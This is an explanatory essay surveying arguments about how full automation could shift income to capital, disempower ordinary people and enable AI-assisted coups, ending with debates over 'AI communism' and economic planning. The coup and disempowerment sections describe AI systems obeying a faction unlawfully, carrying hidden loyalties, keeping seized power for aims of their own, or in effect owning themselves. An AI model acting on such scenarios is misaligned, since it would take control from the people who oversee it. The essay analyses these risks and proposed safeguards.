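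Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 gives mixed evidence for this claim. The company raised $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), more than the $75 billion SpaceX raised in June. Since then, anyone with a brokerage account has been able to buy a share of Anthropic's future profits. But much of the company's growth came before the listing, as Scripps News' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026) shows. Revell's *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (2026) reported that up to 20% of the shares on offer were for retail investors, which comes to about 1% of the company.

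Trammell had become less worried about private markets by June 2026. On Patel's podcast that month, he said that private firms made up well under 20% of the value of US companies, excluding the smallest, that the leading AI companies would probably list soon, and that it would become easier for ordinary people to own a piece of the whole economy. The listing supports his second point but does not help the 42% who own no shares.

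### Why poor countries would stop catching up

For about 75 years, the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest. Trammell and Patel explain this by their large supply of workers who produce little because they lack modern equipment and methods. A rich country has to invent something new to grow, while a poor country can import machines and techniques that already exist, and its workers then produce much more. (Many countries have found this hard in practice, for want of schools or stable institutions.)

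Under full automation, cheap labour would no longer attract factory owners, because robots would cost the same everywhere. A country's income per person would depend on how much capital its people owned to begin with, so the gaps between countries would tend to persist. Young people without wealth would face the same difficulty, because people usually build wealth by saving from their wages.

Natural resources are a partial exception. American companies are building data centres in the Gulf states because of the oil there. But Trammell and Patel put the income from natural resources at around 5% of the world total, so even if the poorest countries owned all of them, they would get only a small part of world income. Foreigners also own some of these resources, including about half of South Africa's.

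On the podcast, Trammell advised such countries to start buying into the AI supply chain now, through national investment funds or by subsidising citizens' share purchases. If returns on capital became very high, he argued, even small savings would soon pay for a lot of consumption. This works only if a country has something to invest before returns rise and the owners of AI are willing to sell.

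### Whether the share would reach 100%

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), the economist Brian Albrecht finds it plausible that AI will raise capital's share of income, perhaps to 70%. That would still leave workers with 30%, and he argues that reaching 100% takes much stronger assumptions.

One way capital's share of income could reach 100% is if machines substitute perfectly for people, leaving people with no comparative advantage in any task. Albrecht writes that labour would then be worthless however much capital there was. That is too strong, because a worker in the table's last column still earns 0.67. Labour's share there falls to 2% only because there are a hundred times as many machines.

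The other route is for capital to keep growing without limit while labour keeps some value. Capital grows only as long as people find it worth saving. Albrecht supposes that savers want 3 to 5% a year to compensate them for waiting. They must also replace capital that wears out, and a larger stock loses more each year. If the return on new capital falls below that 3 to 5% plus the rate of depreciation, the stock stops growing and capital's share of income stays where it is.

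With an elasticity below 1, the return falls towards zero, so growth in the capital stock must eventually stop. With an elasticity above 1, it falls only to a floor. The floor in the example with s = 2 is a squared, or about 11%, and the outcome depends on how fast the machines lose value:

- If depreciation is 5% and impatience 4%, savers need 9%. The return never falls that low, so capital grows for ever and its share approaches 100%.
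- If depreciation is 10%, they need 14%. Capital stops growing at about 59 times its starting level, with a share of 79%.
- If depreciation is 30%, they need 34%. The return at the start is only 33%, so nobody adds to the capital stock at all.

Albrecht thinks it is plausible that advanced AI equipment would lose 30% of its value a year. A chip might lose 5% a year through physical wear, and another 20 to 30% because newer chips are better. The rapid progress that lets AI replace workers would also make last year's AI obsolete, so owners would invest only if they expected returns high enough to cover that loss.

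The 11% floor also makes Trammell and Patel's case look stronger than it is, because the example starts with capital worth only one year's output. In real economies, capital is worth several years' output. If it were worth three, the return would start at 11% and the floor would be about 4%, which is too low even with slow depreciation. So easy substitution alone would not be enough, and machines would also have to produce much more per dollar invested than today's capital does.

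They might well do so. *AI industrial takeoff* uses US data on 398 sectors to estimate how fast an economy could reproduce its factories, mines and power stations if robots and computers did all the work and technology otherwise stayed the same. It estimates that this capital could double in about a year after allowing for depreciation, or in just over two years if robots and computing cost ten times as much as assumed. Capital that doubles every year yields around 100% a year, far above Albrecht's highest hurdle. However, this is a maximum, which assumes that nearly all output is reinvested and that the economy has already shifted towards heavy industry. The estimate also cannot show that returns would stay high for ever. The paper calculates that building enough capital to quadruple the size of the economy would use up most of the world's oil, although other energy sources could replace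 it with somewhat slower growth.

Recent chip prices do not fit Albrecht's account of obsolescence very well either. Patel observed in June that renting an H100, an Nvidia chip for AI, cost more than it had three years earlier, even though much better chips had come out. Better AI models had made the old hardware more profitable to use. A few years of chip shortage are not enough to show what happens in the long run, but they show that fast progress can raise the value of existing machines as well as lower it.

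Trammell himself raised a further difficulty. A hundred times as many robots might not be worth more in total than the original ones. If machines make a hundred times as many goods and the price of those goods falls by 99.5%, people spend half as much on them. They may then spend more of their income on things they specifically want a human to provide, and labour's share could rise. Trammell therefore called the effect of full automation on the overall capital share "ambiguous", a more cautious view than the essay's.

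Trammell still expects capital's share to approach 100%, because machines also create new things to buy. He suggested that a Mongolian economist in 1400 might have predicted that people with enough horses, yurts and yogurt would spend the rest of their money on singers. Instead, people found thousands of other things to want, and singers still get a negligible share of spending. Trammell's conclusion depends on whether new machine-made products keep appearing faster than people tire of the old ones, and economists have little data on that.

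So far there is no sign of machines reproducing themselves without people. *Tracking the economic singularity* is a set of indicators from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab that Trammell helps to run. It traces each dollar spent on electronics through the supply chain and measures the share that becomes capital income. If that share were 100%, no human worker anywhere in the chain would be adding value. Trammell puts it at around 50%, and in July 2026 the lab found it flat or slightly declining, although the capital share of the US economy as a whole was still rising.

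### Which capital would earn the income

So far "capital" has meant everything from chips to barber's chairs. Growiec and colleagues separate the machines from the software that runs on them:

Y = F(K, G(H, AI))

Here K is physical capital, including robots and compute, H is human thinking and AI is the thinking that software does. G combines H and AI into a single supply of instructions, and F combines those instructions with equipment to make output. Growiec and colleagues assume that instructions and equipment need each other, with an elasticity of substitution below 1, because a plan for a bridge is useless without cranes and steel. G changes as AI improves. Software needs human thinking while AI is only a tool, but can replace that thinking once AI can do every essential task.

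At that point, the supply of thinking could grow very quickly, because a company can copy a trained model onto any suitable chip in moments, though it cannot copy the chip itself. Extra thinking would then lose value as the extra hammers did, and hardware would be the scarce input, as the carpenter's hands were. Under the earlier formula, with an elasticity of 0.5, a hundredfold increase in thinking and no increase in hardware would raise hardware's share of income from 33% to 98%.

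This is why Growiec and colleagues expect nearly all income to go eventually to physical capital, and almost none to AI software or human work. Before then, software's share might soar until chips and robots ran short. Inequality could temporarily rise above its eventual level, because even fewer people own leading AI models than own capital in general. A company such as Anthropic or OpenAI might therefore earn enormous profits early on and still lose out later to the owners of data centres and robot factories, unless it had bought some of its own. Trammell and Patel note a precedent in railways, whose gains went mostly to people who shipped goods on them, not to railway owners or engineers.

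The conclusion holds only if thinking continues to outgrow hardware. But Growiec and colleagues assume that owners would respond by building more hardware, so that the two eventually grow at the same rate. If the two rates became exactly equal, hardware's share of income would level off below 100%, and the owners of software would keep some of the income. Human thinkers would still get almost nothing, because AI would supply nearly all the thinking.

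### Who would own the machines

All of these calculations assume that people would own the capital. In his January 2026 reply, *Dos Capital*, Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that Trammell and Patel's conclusion follows from their premises but thinks several unstated premises are unlikely to hold: that people remain the main owners, that they can still make sensible investment decisions when AI systems far surpass them, and that everyone keeps respecting property rights however large the fortunes become.

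Trammell and Patel reason that capital would gradually pass to whoever saved the most and invested the best. If AI systems could own property, the same reasoning would favour them over human owners, because an AI system that consumed almost nothing could save a larger share of its income than even the thriftiest billionaire. Growiec and colleagues describe an economy in which AI systems respect human property but accumulate their own until the human share is negligible.

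Mowshowitz also doubts that inequality among people would matter much in itself if everyone were rich by today's standards. Trammell and Patel want a steep global tax on capital to limit inequality. Albrecht thinks this tax would reduce wages for as long as people still earned any. Mowshowitz argues that a very small tax could keep everybody in great comfort in such a productive economy. But people with no capital and no useful labour would have nothing to bargain with, so they would depend on whoever held power being willing to collect the tax.

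## The case that ordinary people would lose political power

Voters could instruct a government to collect Mowshowitz's small tax and share out the money. Suppose they do, in a country where machines do nearly all the work, and a tax on AI companies gives everyone a basic income. Some years later, a new government decides to halve the payment. Workers today could resist such a cut by striking, protesting or voting the government out, and the government would have to consider how many police and soldiers would side with them. In the automated country, a strike would stop nothing, and the other methods might not work either.

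Three arguments that ordinary people would lose political power appeared in the first four months of 2025. They are easy to confuse because all three begin with machines replacing people. One is that a government that gets its money from AI would have little motive to keep its people educated and prosperous. Another is that people would gradually lose influence over the economy, culture and the state together, without anyone planning it. The third is that a small group could use obedient machines to seize by force a country that it could not seize today.

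### Governments and companies that no longer profit from people

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) give two reasons why powerful organisations look after people. People bring in money, through taxes or profits, and they can affect whether leaders stay in power, by voting or threatening revolt. AI would remove the first reason.

Suppose a government spends $150,000 on a girl's schooling, and the schooling raises her earnings over her career by $1 million. At a tax rate of 30%, the government gets back $300,000, twice what it spent. If machines do all the work, her schooling adds nothing to tax revenue. The government may still fund it because ministers value education or parents vote, but would no longer get its money back. Drago and Laine apply the same reasoning to roads, reliable courts, free speech and support for small businesses, all of which make people more productive.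 Companies have similar motives. Silicon Valley firms gave programmers free meals and did their laundry because good programmers were hard to hire.

Drago and Laine argue that a job still needs funding even if customers want a human being to do it, which people often give as a reason some jobs will survive. Parents may well always want human teachers, for example, but somebody still has to fund the school.

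The name "intelligence curse" comes from the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with more varied economies. Drago and Laine expect AI to have a stronger effect than oil. Oil runs out, so even a selfish ruler has some reason to develop other industries, and an oil state still needs people to staff its army and ministries. A state living on AI would have neither that reason to develop other industries nor that need for people.

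Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022, corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of government revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Oil supplies about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia, and mining supplies about a third in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. They think the curse will be taking hold when other countries' sources of revenue resemble those of these three. But Norway and Congo rely on resources for almost the same share of revenue, even though Norway is among the richest countries in the world and Congo is among the five poorest. The measure can show that a government has less financial reason to care about its people, but not how it will treat them.

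The series grew out of Laine's December 2024 essay, *Capital, AGI, and human ambition*. Drago wrote his original essay, *The Intelligence Curse*, to name Laine's idea and collect evidence for it. Laine's essay was partly about how hard it is to turn money into results. Jeff Bezos's rocket company, Blue Origin, started two years before SpaceX and had more money for most of its history, but SpaceX has far outdone it. A rich person has to find talented people, recognise their talent and persuade them to work on someone else's project. An AI system with the same talent would have no project of its own, and anyone who could pay for the computing could run a thousand copies of it.

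Money would therefore buy more than it does now, and talented people without money could achieve much less. Drago and Laine expect social mobility to stop, with people explaining someone's importance by saying "my uncle was technical staff at OpenAI". The loss of mobility would matter even in a country that shared its wealth generously, because an established elite would no longer have to worry about newcomers displacing it.

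This would require AI to do nearly all work, including physical work, and to do what its owners want. It would not have to arrive suddenly or belong to a single company. Drago and Laine expect fairly gradual progress and several rival powers. They think rivalry would make matters worse, because a country that spent its AI revenue on a basic income could fall behind one that spent it on more AI. They draw a parallel with ancient warfare, in which only a small elite in chariots could fight with bronze because it was scarce, and that elite dominated. Power spread out again with iron, which was plentiful enough to arm a large part of the population.

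Control would go to the governments, AI companies, and owners of land, energy and compute that already had a lot of it. They would gain little from ordinary people, but in a very rich economy they would also gain little by impoverishing them. If a tax of 1% kept everyone comfortable, abolishing it would make the owners only about 1% richer. Drago and Laine reply that neither greed nor competition between states has a natural stopping point, and that people should worry about any arrangement in which they have no power. This is a good reason to doubt that the tax would last for ever, but it does not show that it would end soon.

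### What a vote would be worth

AI would not obviously remove the second reason for looking after people, which is that they vote. A vote counts the same whether the voter is a surgeon or lives on a basic income. Retired people already do little paid work, and democratic governments are careful not to offend them, though workers' taxes still pay for most of what retired people get.

Drago and Laine accept much of this. They think democracy is probably necessary for escaping the curse, and they note that Norway had been a stable democracy for decades before it found oil. They have less hope for people in autocracies, where the usual way to win concessions is to frighten the ruler. A ruler can withdraw the concessions once the danger has passed. Drago and Laine also expect AI surveillance and cheap armed drones to make revolts easy to detect and defeat.

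In December 2025, the podcast host Zershaaneh Qureshi told Rose Hadshar, of the research group Forethought, that it was hard to see why a country like the United States would roll back political rights that people had spent decades winning. Hadshar does not expect it to. In the future she described, elections go on as before, but small groups within the parties choose the candidates with the help of AI systems that favour the large technology companies. Nobody has a job, so candidates compete over what the state will hand out, and the one who offers the most wins. Voters are getting richer and see little to complain about. A few oligarchs decide foreign policy and where investment goes, and they influence what people believe, for instance about whether AI systems deserve rights.

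Drago and Laine expect governments to have reason to slash public spending once people bring in no revenue. In Hadshar's account, competition for votes instead pushes basic income payments up, and a government that halved them would lose the next election. In terms of the four kinds of control, voters would keep an income and a formal power of removal, but lose any say in what the AI systems do.

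Besides the end of work, her account requires that the AI systems that help choose candidates and inform voters are biased, and that too few people notice. A country with full automation, independent journalists and trustworthy AI advisers might still hold elections that mattered. Hadshar doubts that people could simply refuse to use biased systems, because she expects events to move so fast that journalists and judges will need AI to keep up. *Extreme power concentration*, an analysis by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, adds that elections might be too infrequent to have much influence. An economy that doubled every year would be sixteen times as large by the end of a four-year term.

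### Losing influence when nobody takes it

In Hadshar's account somebody still decides, even if voters do not. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a process that could eventually leave even the oligarchs without control. According to the paper, economies, cultures and states produce more or less what people want partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting, boycotting or choosing what to buy. But Kulveit and colleagues think it may matter more that all three depend on human work and judgement, and so cannot stray too far from what people need. This influence is easy to overlook because no society has ever lost it.

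Most households get their spending money from wages. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP, so most production serves households. If households had a much smaller share of income, more of the economy would go to producing what AI companies and their systems buy, such as power stations and chips.

States need people for more than taxes. Police and soldiers come from the population they control, and they can refuse an order. Officials and judges use discretion when they apply rules to individual cases. AI systems might do these jobs faster and with less corruption, but each replacement would remove a person who could have objected. If AI systems also drafted and interpreted laws, the laws might become too complicated for anyone to follow without AI help.

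The effect on culture is less obvious. Ideas have always needed people to pass them on, so an ideology that ruined the communities that adopted it tended to disappear with them, which limited the harm it could do. If AI systems came to write, recommend and discuss most of what circulates, a harmful idea could spread even if its human believers died out. Tom Davidson of Forethought calls this a great point in his rough notes, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*.

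Kulveit and colleagues give a small example from 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes took on a moody and occasionally hostile character that called itself Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and this text ended up in the training data of later models. Models from other companies could then take on the same character after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, but it survived partly because machines could easily reproduce it.

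David Duvenaud, a computer scientist who co-wrote the paper, told Robert Wiblin in an interview that "life can only get so bad when you're needed." He thinks Western states have treated their citizens well for two or three centuries because they needed workers and soldiers.

This could happen without anyone intending it. A company that insists on human approval for every decision will lose business to a faster competitor, and governments face the same pressure from rival governments. Employers of people must follow minimum wage and safety rules and pay payroll taxes, while few equivalent rules apply to AI. Students stop training for work they expect machines to take over, so fewer people can do it and the machines take over sooner.

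The three systems might be able to correct each other. For example, a state could tax AI companies and give the money to households that had lost their wages, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that this would transfer the problem to the state. Citizens would depend on the state for their income, whereas before automation it had depended on them for revenue, so it would gain leverage over them. Their safety would then rely entirely on the state remaining responsive to them when it had less need to be. One system can also influence another harmfully, as when the tobacco industry used its wealth for decades to shape both laws and public attitudes.

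Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In the milder one, people may be richer than today but have less and less say in decisions. They compare this to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and larger audiences than ever, while their cultures have little influence in the states around them. In the severe one, which they think could end in human extinction, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until some people can't afford necessities.

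On this argument, ordinary people could lose political power even if every AI system did exactly what its user asked and AI improved without sudden jumps. But AI would have to outcompete people in almost every role, including management, government and companionship, and people would have to hand over decisions as well as tasks. In the end, there might be no human in control. Owners might be unable to follow what their systems were doing, and some systems might in effect own themselves.

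If AI systems did reliably serve their users, though, both owners and ordinary people could ask theirs whether they were losing control and how to prevent it. Hadshar thinks AI tools might even help the majority organise much faster than it can now, making it more powerful than it has ever been. Kulveit and colleagues themselves propose AI delegates that would argue for people's interests at machine speed.

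An AI adviser's warning that everyone is handing over too many decisions does not help much if anyone who acts on it alone would be ruined. A company that stops handing over decisions while its competitors continue will still lose customers. Citizens might also get their advice from systems that favour the companies that built them, while governments keep the most capable models for themselves.

This reply works best if there are many competitors. If a handful of companies or governments controlled most of the AI, they could agree to go more slowly and keep people in charge, but those people would be their own leaders. The argument is therefore more convincing about how most people could lose influence than about how everyone could.

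*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled while some essential tasks still needed people, those people would keep their leverage. A slow process would also leave more time for elections and new laws to interrupt it, if people could see it happening. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, how much those systems spend without supervision, and the complexity of new legislation.

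### Rulers who no longer need obedience

Kulveit and colleagues treat a soldier's ability to refuse an order as one check among many, but it is central to *AI-enabled coups*, published in April 2025 by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. A person who wants to seize a government needs soldiers to act, officials to carry out instructions and many others to stand aside. Any of them may refuse, and each has to guess what the rest will do.

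Suppose a government that has halved the basic income cancels an election it is about to lose. Today the police and the army would have to decide whether to enforce the cancellation. If AI systems did their work and obeyed only the president, the president could enforce it without their cooperation.

The same reasoning applies to any large project. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed 130,000 people at its peak, and 80,000 Hours puts Amazon's workforce at 1.5 million. Leaders of such organisations need most people to keep turning up, even if not everyone agrees with them. A leader with an AI workforce could attempt things that hardly anyone would willingly help with.

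Coups almost never happen in mature democracies. This is reassuring about the next few years, but less so about a time when AI systems could replace the people whose refusal to take part would make a coup fail. Such a coup would require AI good enough to do the work of soldiers, officials and strategists. The systems would have to obey a person or a small group even when that meant breaking the law, either openly or because someone had secretly built them that way. And nobody else could have AI capable of stopping them. None of these conditions requires the whole economy to be automated, so the coup could come while most people still had jobs.

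A successful coup would put a faction in control, such as a head of state and a few allies or the executives of an AI company, but its control might not last. In an online discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one participant argued that the plotters would have to trust AI to seize power for them and could not easily use people to keep watch on it. If the AI had aims of its own, it could keep the power. A reader of *The Intelligence Curse* objected more broadly that AI able to run a whole economy would already be too dangerous for anybody to control, in which case it would hardly matter who owned it.

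Other powerful people, including legislators, judges, generals, rival companies and foreign governments, would have strong reasons to prevent a coup. 80,000 Hours points out that concentrated power would harm nearly everyone, including most of those who are powerful now, since only a few could end up on top. Their ability to prevent a coup would depend on seeing the danger in time and having AI of similar quality, so the size of any one developer's lead would matter a great deal.

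Hadshar doubts that powerful people would all come to their senses together, because they already compete for advantage and she sees little sign of them stopping. Rivalry among elites may not protect the public either. A dozen companies and governments could prevent any one of them from taking over and still agree to divide control among themselves. Hadshar raises the possibility that AI systems could enforce such a deal permanently.

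### Machines that refuse

A more direct remedy would be to train AI systems to obey the law and to refuse, as soldiers can, any order to help seize power, whoever gives it. They might be more reliable than human soldiers, who have often obeyed unlawful orders out of fear or loyalty. A well-designed system would refuse every time, in every unit. 80,000 Hours lists such training among the measures it considers promising, along with auditing AI systems for hidden loyalties and giving legislatures, as well as the executive, access to the best AI.

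Somebody has to install the safeguard, and the people it restrains may be able to remove it. A government might rush AI into its army during a confrontation with a rival and postpone testing. Even careful testing might miss an AI's hidden loyalty. The law gives only partial protection, because a leader who controls parliament and the courts can often make an abuse legal before ordering it. A system trained only to follow the law would carry out a lawful atrocity that a human officer might refuse to commit.

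Safeguards against one group can also strengthen another. Hadshar gives the example of audits that stop an AI company from building secret loyalties into its models. These would make it harder for the company to stage a coup, but would also stop a well-meaning company from including a way to disable its systems if a government used them to seize power. Government oversight restrains AI companies but gives officials more opportunity for abuse. Requiring several bodies that do not trust each other to agree before anyone can change what military AI will obey would reduce both dangers, though it would make such changes slower.

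A loss of political power could be unusually hard to reverse. Nazi Germany fell because other countries defeated it, and Hadshar thinks competition with other powers also helped to bring down the Soviet Union. A regime that ruled the whole world would have no outside rivals. A dictator's death might not end the regime either, because AI systems could go on following the dictator's instructions indefinitely.

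### A small chance of a very bad outcome

In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the Oxford economist Carvalho (2025) asks "who controls those who control the AI". He treats extreme concentration as a tail risk, meaning that it may be unlikely but would be catastrophic. His account overlaps with all three arguments and describes three processes that could amplify AI's effects.

One scenario begins with governments that badly want growth and fear falling behind their rivals, so they exempt AI companies from ordinary rules. The companies use this advantage to buy up other industries, such as energy and logistics, and become partners of the security services. They could then cut off AI to a country or competitor that could no longer do without it, which Carvalho compares to a national strike. The owners of the machines would then have the leverage that workers used to have.

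Financiers, skilled professionals and labourers have always needed each other, and Carvalho thinks this mutual need supported public education and other egalitarian institutions. In a process similar to the intelligence curse, an elite that could get everything from machines would have a reason to dismantle those institutions and no reason to support a basic income.

In the remaining process, people who expect to lose to machines may stop learning difficult skills, leaving their children with fewer skilled adults to learn from. AI would then overtake people sooner, partly because people had become less skilled. Carvalho therefore thinks total output could shrink, a much gloomier forecast than Trammell and Patel's. Of the three processes, only the growth of giant companies depends on the leading AI developers being hard for rivals to catch up with.

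Even a small chance of this outcome would justify some precautions, so Carvalho does not need to show that it is probable. But how much to give up for those precautions depends on how small the chance is, and he offers no figure. 80,000 Hours gives no figure for its own version either, saying only that the probability is high enough to be very concerning, though the outcome is far from certain.

In the 80,000 Hours analysis, the danger comes mainly from several developments reinforcing each other. Great wealth would make it easier to buy political influence and prepare a seizure of power, and a group that had seized a government could use it to get richer. Both would be easier if people could not tell what was happening because events moved too fast, companies kept their best systems secret, or AI advisers gave slanted answers. People may also be slow to react because they don't expect to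 be affected themselves. In a 2023 survey that Carvalho cites, 62% of respondents expected AI to have a major impact on the workforce within twenty years, but only 28% thought it would affect their own job.

The same analysis lists reasons why power might stay spread out. AI might be less persuasive than people fear, or not good enough at improving itself to give any developer a lasting lead. Existing laws and political pressure might be enough to redistribute the gains. If people doubted that AI systems would follow instructions, companies would use them less, and a would-be dictator would have to consider that they might turn on him.

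## The case for common ownership, or "AI communism"

If the danger is that a few people will own or command the machines, one remedy is for everyone to own them together and share what they make according to need. Advocates call this AI communism. It goes much further than having the state take shares in AI companies, because private owners would no longer decide what the machines produce. Critics usually mean something different by the phrase.

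### Two meanings of the phrase

The British writer Aaron Bastani gave this hope its best-known name in his book *Fully Automated Luxury Communism* (2019). According to *Rising With the Robots* (Cox, 2020), a survey of socialist writing on automation, Bastani wants society to take over the kind of planning that large companies already do and use it for socially useful ends. In 2021 the musician Grimes, then Elon Musk's partner, told her TikTok followers that AI was "actually the fastest path to communism" (Axios, *Grimes*). She thought AI could automate farming and weed out corruption, so that everyone could live comfortably without having to work.

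The investor Peter Thiel also linked AI with communism, but he meant an authority that can watch and direct everybody, not the shared plenty Grimes had in mind. In a debate with LinkedIn's founder, Reid Hoffman, which crypto.news' *Peter Thiel and Reid Hoffman* dates to early 2018, he said that "Crypto is libertarian, AI is communist". He also said, according to Grabien's *Peter Thiel*, that the Chinese Communist Party hates cryptocurrency and loves AI. In a later speech, which Boing Boing (2019) quoted, he connected AI with centralised databases and constant surveillance. Much of the argument about AI communism is over whether a society could have shared plenty without such an authority.

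Socialists also disagree about how seriously to take the technology. In *Marxism in the Age of AI*, Villarreal (2026) complains that most of the left-wing press dismisses talk of human-level AI as marketing. He quotes a 2025 editorial in *n+1* that predicted progress would stall, and points to long-open mathematical problems that AI has solved since. He thinks machines as capable as people at every task could arrive by 2040 and would begin "a new phase of class struggle". *AI Socialism* (Chapman, 2026) describes the career of the campaigner Zhao Levi, who attacks the AI industry in an *Anti-AI Manifesto* but hopes machines will free people from drudgery. In September 2026 Levi called on the Democratic Socialists of America to set up a working group on AI and prepare proposals for its 2027 convention.

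### The advocates' case

Advocates argue that if machines did the work people do only for the money, people would be free to choose how to spend their time. In his essay *Four Futures*, written around the time of the 2011 Occupy Wall Street protests, the American writer Peter Frase argues that this would not lead to general idleness, because many people who can afford the choice already become social workers or start small organic farms when they could earn far more elsewhere.

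Another argument is that AI was never really private. In *Så kan AI bli en kraft för frigörelse* (2026), an essay in the Swedish socialist newspaper Flamman, the technology critic Evgeny Morozov describes AI as humanity's collected knowledge, which Silicon Valley has seized. He wants the public to take control of it, following the Swedish labour movement's example of acting for itself. To illustrate what people might gain, he cites Loren Cole, a cook in Lancashire who received a £60 parking fine in 2024. Cole contested it with help from ChatGPT, won in court, billed the parking company for his time and came away with £462.

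AI models learn from the writing of millions of people, most of them unpaid, but training a model also takes chips, electricity and skilled engineers. The argument does not settle how much of the result each contributor should own, and it supports paying everyone a royalty at least as well as it supports common ownership. Some socialists think a change of owner would not be enough. According to Cox, the "communist orientation to AI" that Nick Dyer-Witheford, Atle Mikkola Kjøsen and James Steinhoff proposed in 2019 would also involve retraining the systems, because companies have built their own aims into them.

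Advocates also say that private ownership keeps abundant things artificially scarce. This argument is strongest for software, because copying a trained model costs almost nothing, so a company that charges for access is limiting something that could be nearly free. It is much weaker for chips, power stations and land, which would be scarce whoever owned them. If Growiec and colleagues are right that hardware will eventually earn nearly all the income, most of the scarcity will be real.

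### Frase's four futures

Frase imagines that machines can do all the work, then asks how people would live. His answer depends on whether energy and materials are plentiful, and on whether people are equal or an elite rules the rest.

| | Equality | Hierarchy |
|---|---|---|
| **Abundance** | Communism | Rentism |
| **Scarcity** | Socialism | Exterminism |

Frase's model for communism is *Star Trek*, in which a "replicator" makes any object on request. People would still compete for respect and reputation. But someone admired as a musician could not turn that admiration into political influence, whereas money today buys most kinds of status.

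In rentism the replicator works just as well, but companies own the designs of everything it makes. Captain Picard has to pay a licence fee for each cup of Earl Grey tea. The elite might defend this arrangement even though the tea costs nothing to make, because they value not only goods but also power over other people. But customers need an income to pay the fees, and the only jobs left are in designing products, advertising them, suing people who copy them and guarding the rich. Machines could take over many of those jobs too. The licence owners as a group would then benefit if the state taxed them and gave their customers money to spend, but each owner would prefer the others to pay.

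If energy and materials are scarce, an equal society has to ration them. Frase suggests giving everyone a regular payment that buys permits to use a certain amount of energy and resources, which people could trade freely. He calls this socialism. In a hierarchical society, the rich would have no use for the poor as workers and would see them as a threat and as competitors for resources. The rich might pay the poor off, or hide from them behind walls and drones. Frase fears the rich would eventually kill them, so he calls this future exterminism.

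The machines are the same in all four futures, so automation does not determine which one occurs. Bastani agrees in *Grimes is Right About Communism and AI* (2021), arguing that AI will make inequality worse under the present economic system and that the left needs a programme of laws, taxes and eventually public ownership. Jacobin's *Democratize AI or Make the AI Oligarchy an Inevitability* likewise says the outcome depends on who owns the robots.

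Frase treats equality as given and does not explain how a society would reach or keep it. He also sets aside the problem of managing workers, since there are none. But in his socialist future, someone still has to decide how much electricity goes to bakeries and how much to hospitals.

### What a planner would have to calculate

Economists have argued since 1920 about whether anyone could make such decisions well. That year, the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises said that socialist planners could not. He argued, as Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) explain in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, that without private ownership of machines, land and factories there would be no market in them, and so no real prices. A planner therefore could not tell whether steel would be more useful in a bridge or a tractor. In the 1930s, Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner replied that a planning board could set the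 prices itself.

A small example shows what the planner needs. Suppose robots make only bread and clothes, and 120 robot-hours and 120 units of electricity are available each day. A crate of bread takes one robot-hour and two units of electricity. A crate of clothes takes two robot-hours and one unit of electricity. The planner values a crate of bread at 4 and a crate of clothes at 5. If B and C are the numbers of crates, the problem is:

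maximise 4B + 5C

subject to B + 2C ≤ 120 (robot-hours) and 2B + C ≤ 120 (electricity), with neither B nor C below zero

| Crates of bread | Crates of clothes | Robot-hours used | Electricity used | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0 | 60 | 120 | 240 |
| 0 | 60 | 120 | 60 | 300 |
| 40 | 40 | 120 | 120 | 360 |

The best plan is 40 crates of each. The calculation also produces what economists call shadow prices, which are the amounts that one more unit of each input would add to the total value. The shadow price is 2 for a robot-hour and 1 for a unit of electricity. If a chair takes three robot-hours and one unit of electricity, its inputs are worth 7 in their present use, so chairs are worth making only if the planner values each one at more than 7.

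This partly answers Mises, because the planner has prices for machines and electricity even though nobody buys or sells them. The Soviet economist Leonid Kantorovich, who won a Nobel prize, wanted to use such prices to carry out the state's plans. Frase blames his failure partly on the limited computing power of the time and partly on officials who did not want to give up their privileges.

A real economy has millions of products, but each uses only a small fraction of the possible inputs, and modern computers can solve very large problems of this type. P2P Foundation's *Problem with Technosocialism* recounts that Lange himself later suggested giving the equations to a computer, and argues that today's proposals repeat the ones he and Lerner made. The legal scholar Feng Xiang, quoted in Robson and Tosi's *AI and Political Economy*, goes further and says that AI offers "a real alternative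 to the market signals" for the first time.

Advocates also point out that large companies already plan on a huge scale. From 1987 Walmart linked its stores by satellite to its headquarters, where managers decided which items each store would stock and in what quantities. In the 1980s the bakery chain Mrs. Fields also used a computer system to decide when each shop should mix dough and hand out free samples. But Walmart can look up what a lorry or a litre of fuel costs in markets outside the company, and it loses customers if it plans badly. A planner for the whole economy would have no outside prices to consult, and dissatisfied customers could not switch to a competitor.

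### What more computing power would not supply

Somebody has to give the computer its numbers. In the example, these are the quantities of robot-hours and electricity, the inputs for each crate, and the values of 4 and 5.

Friedrich Hayek, who made the most influential case against economic planning, argued in 1945 that much of what planners need to know exists only in the heads of people on the spot. A shipping agent knows which lorries will travel half empty this afternoon. A baker may know that one oven burns loaves in damp weather but never have written it down. Acemoglu (2023), replying to hopes for "AI socialism", stresses that Hayek was also concerned with how people create new information. For example, nobody knows how many customers want a new kind of bread until someone bakes it and puts a price on it.

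Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think AI weakens a good part of this argument. Sensors and sales records now capture much of what only a shopkeeper used to know, and AI can learn some skills by watching experts. They also have a model of when it pays to centralise control. Headquarters owns N similar cafés but can keep track of only K of them. Coordination multiplies the value of each manager's efforts by λ, and α is the share of that value, before coordination, that a manager could achieve alone. Central ownership is certain to be more efficient if:

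λ > (N/K) × [1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)]

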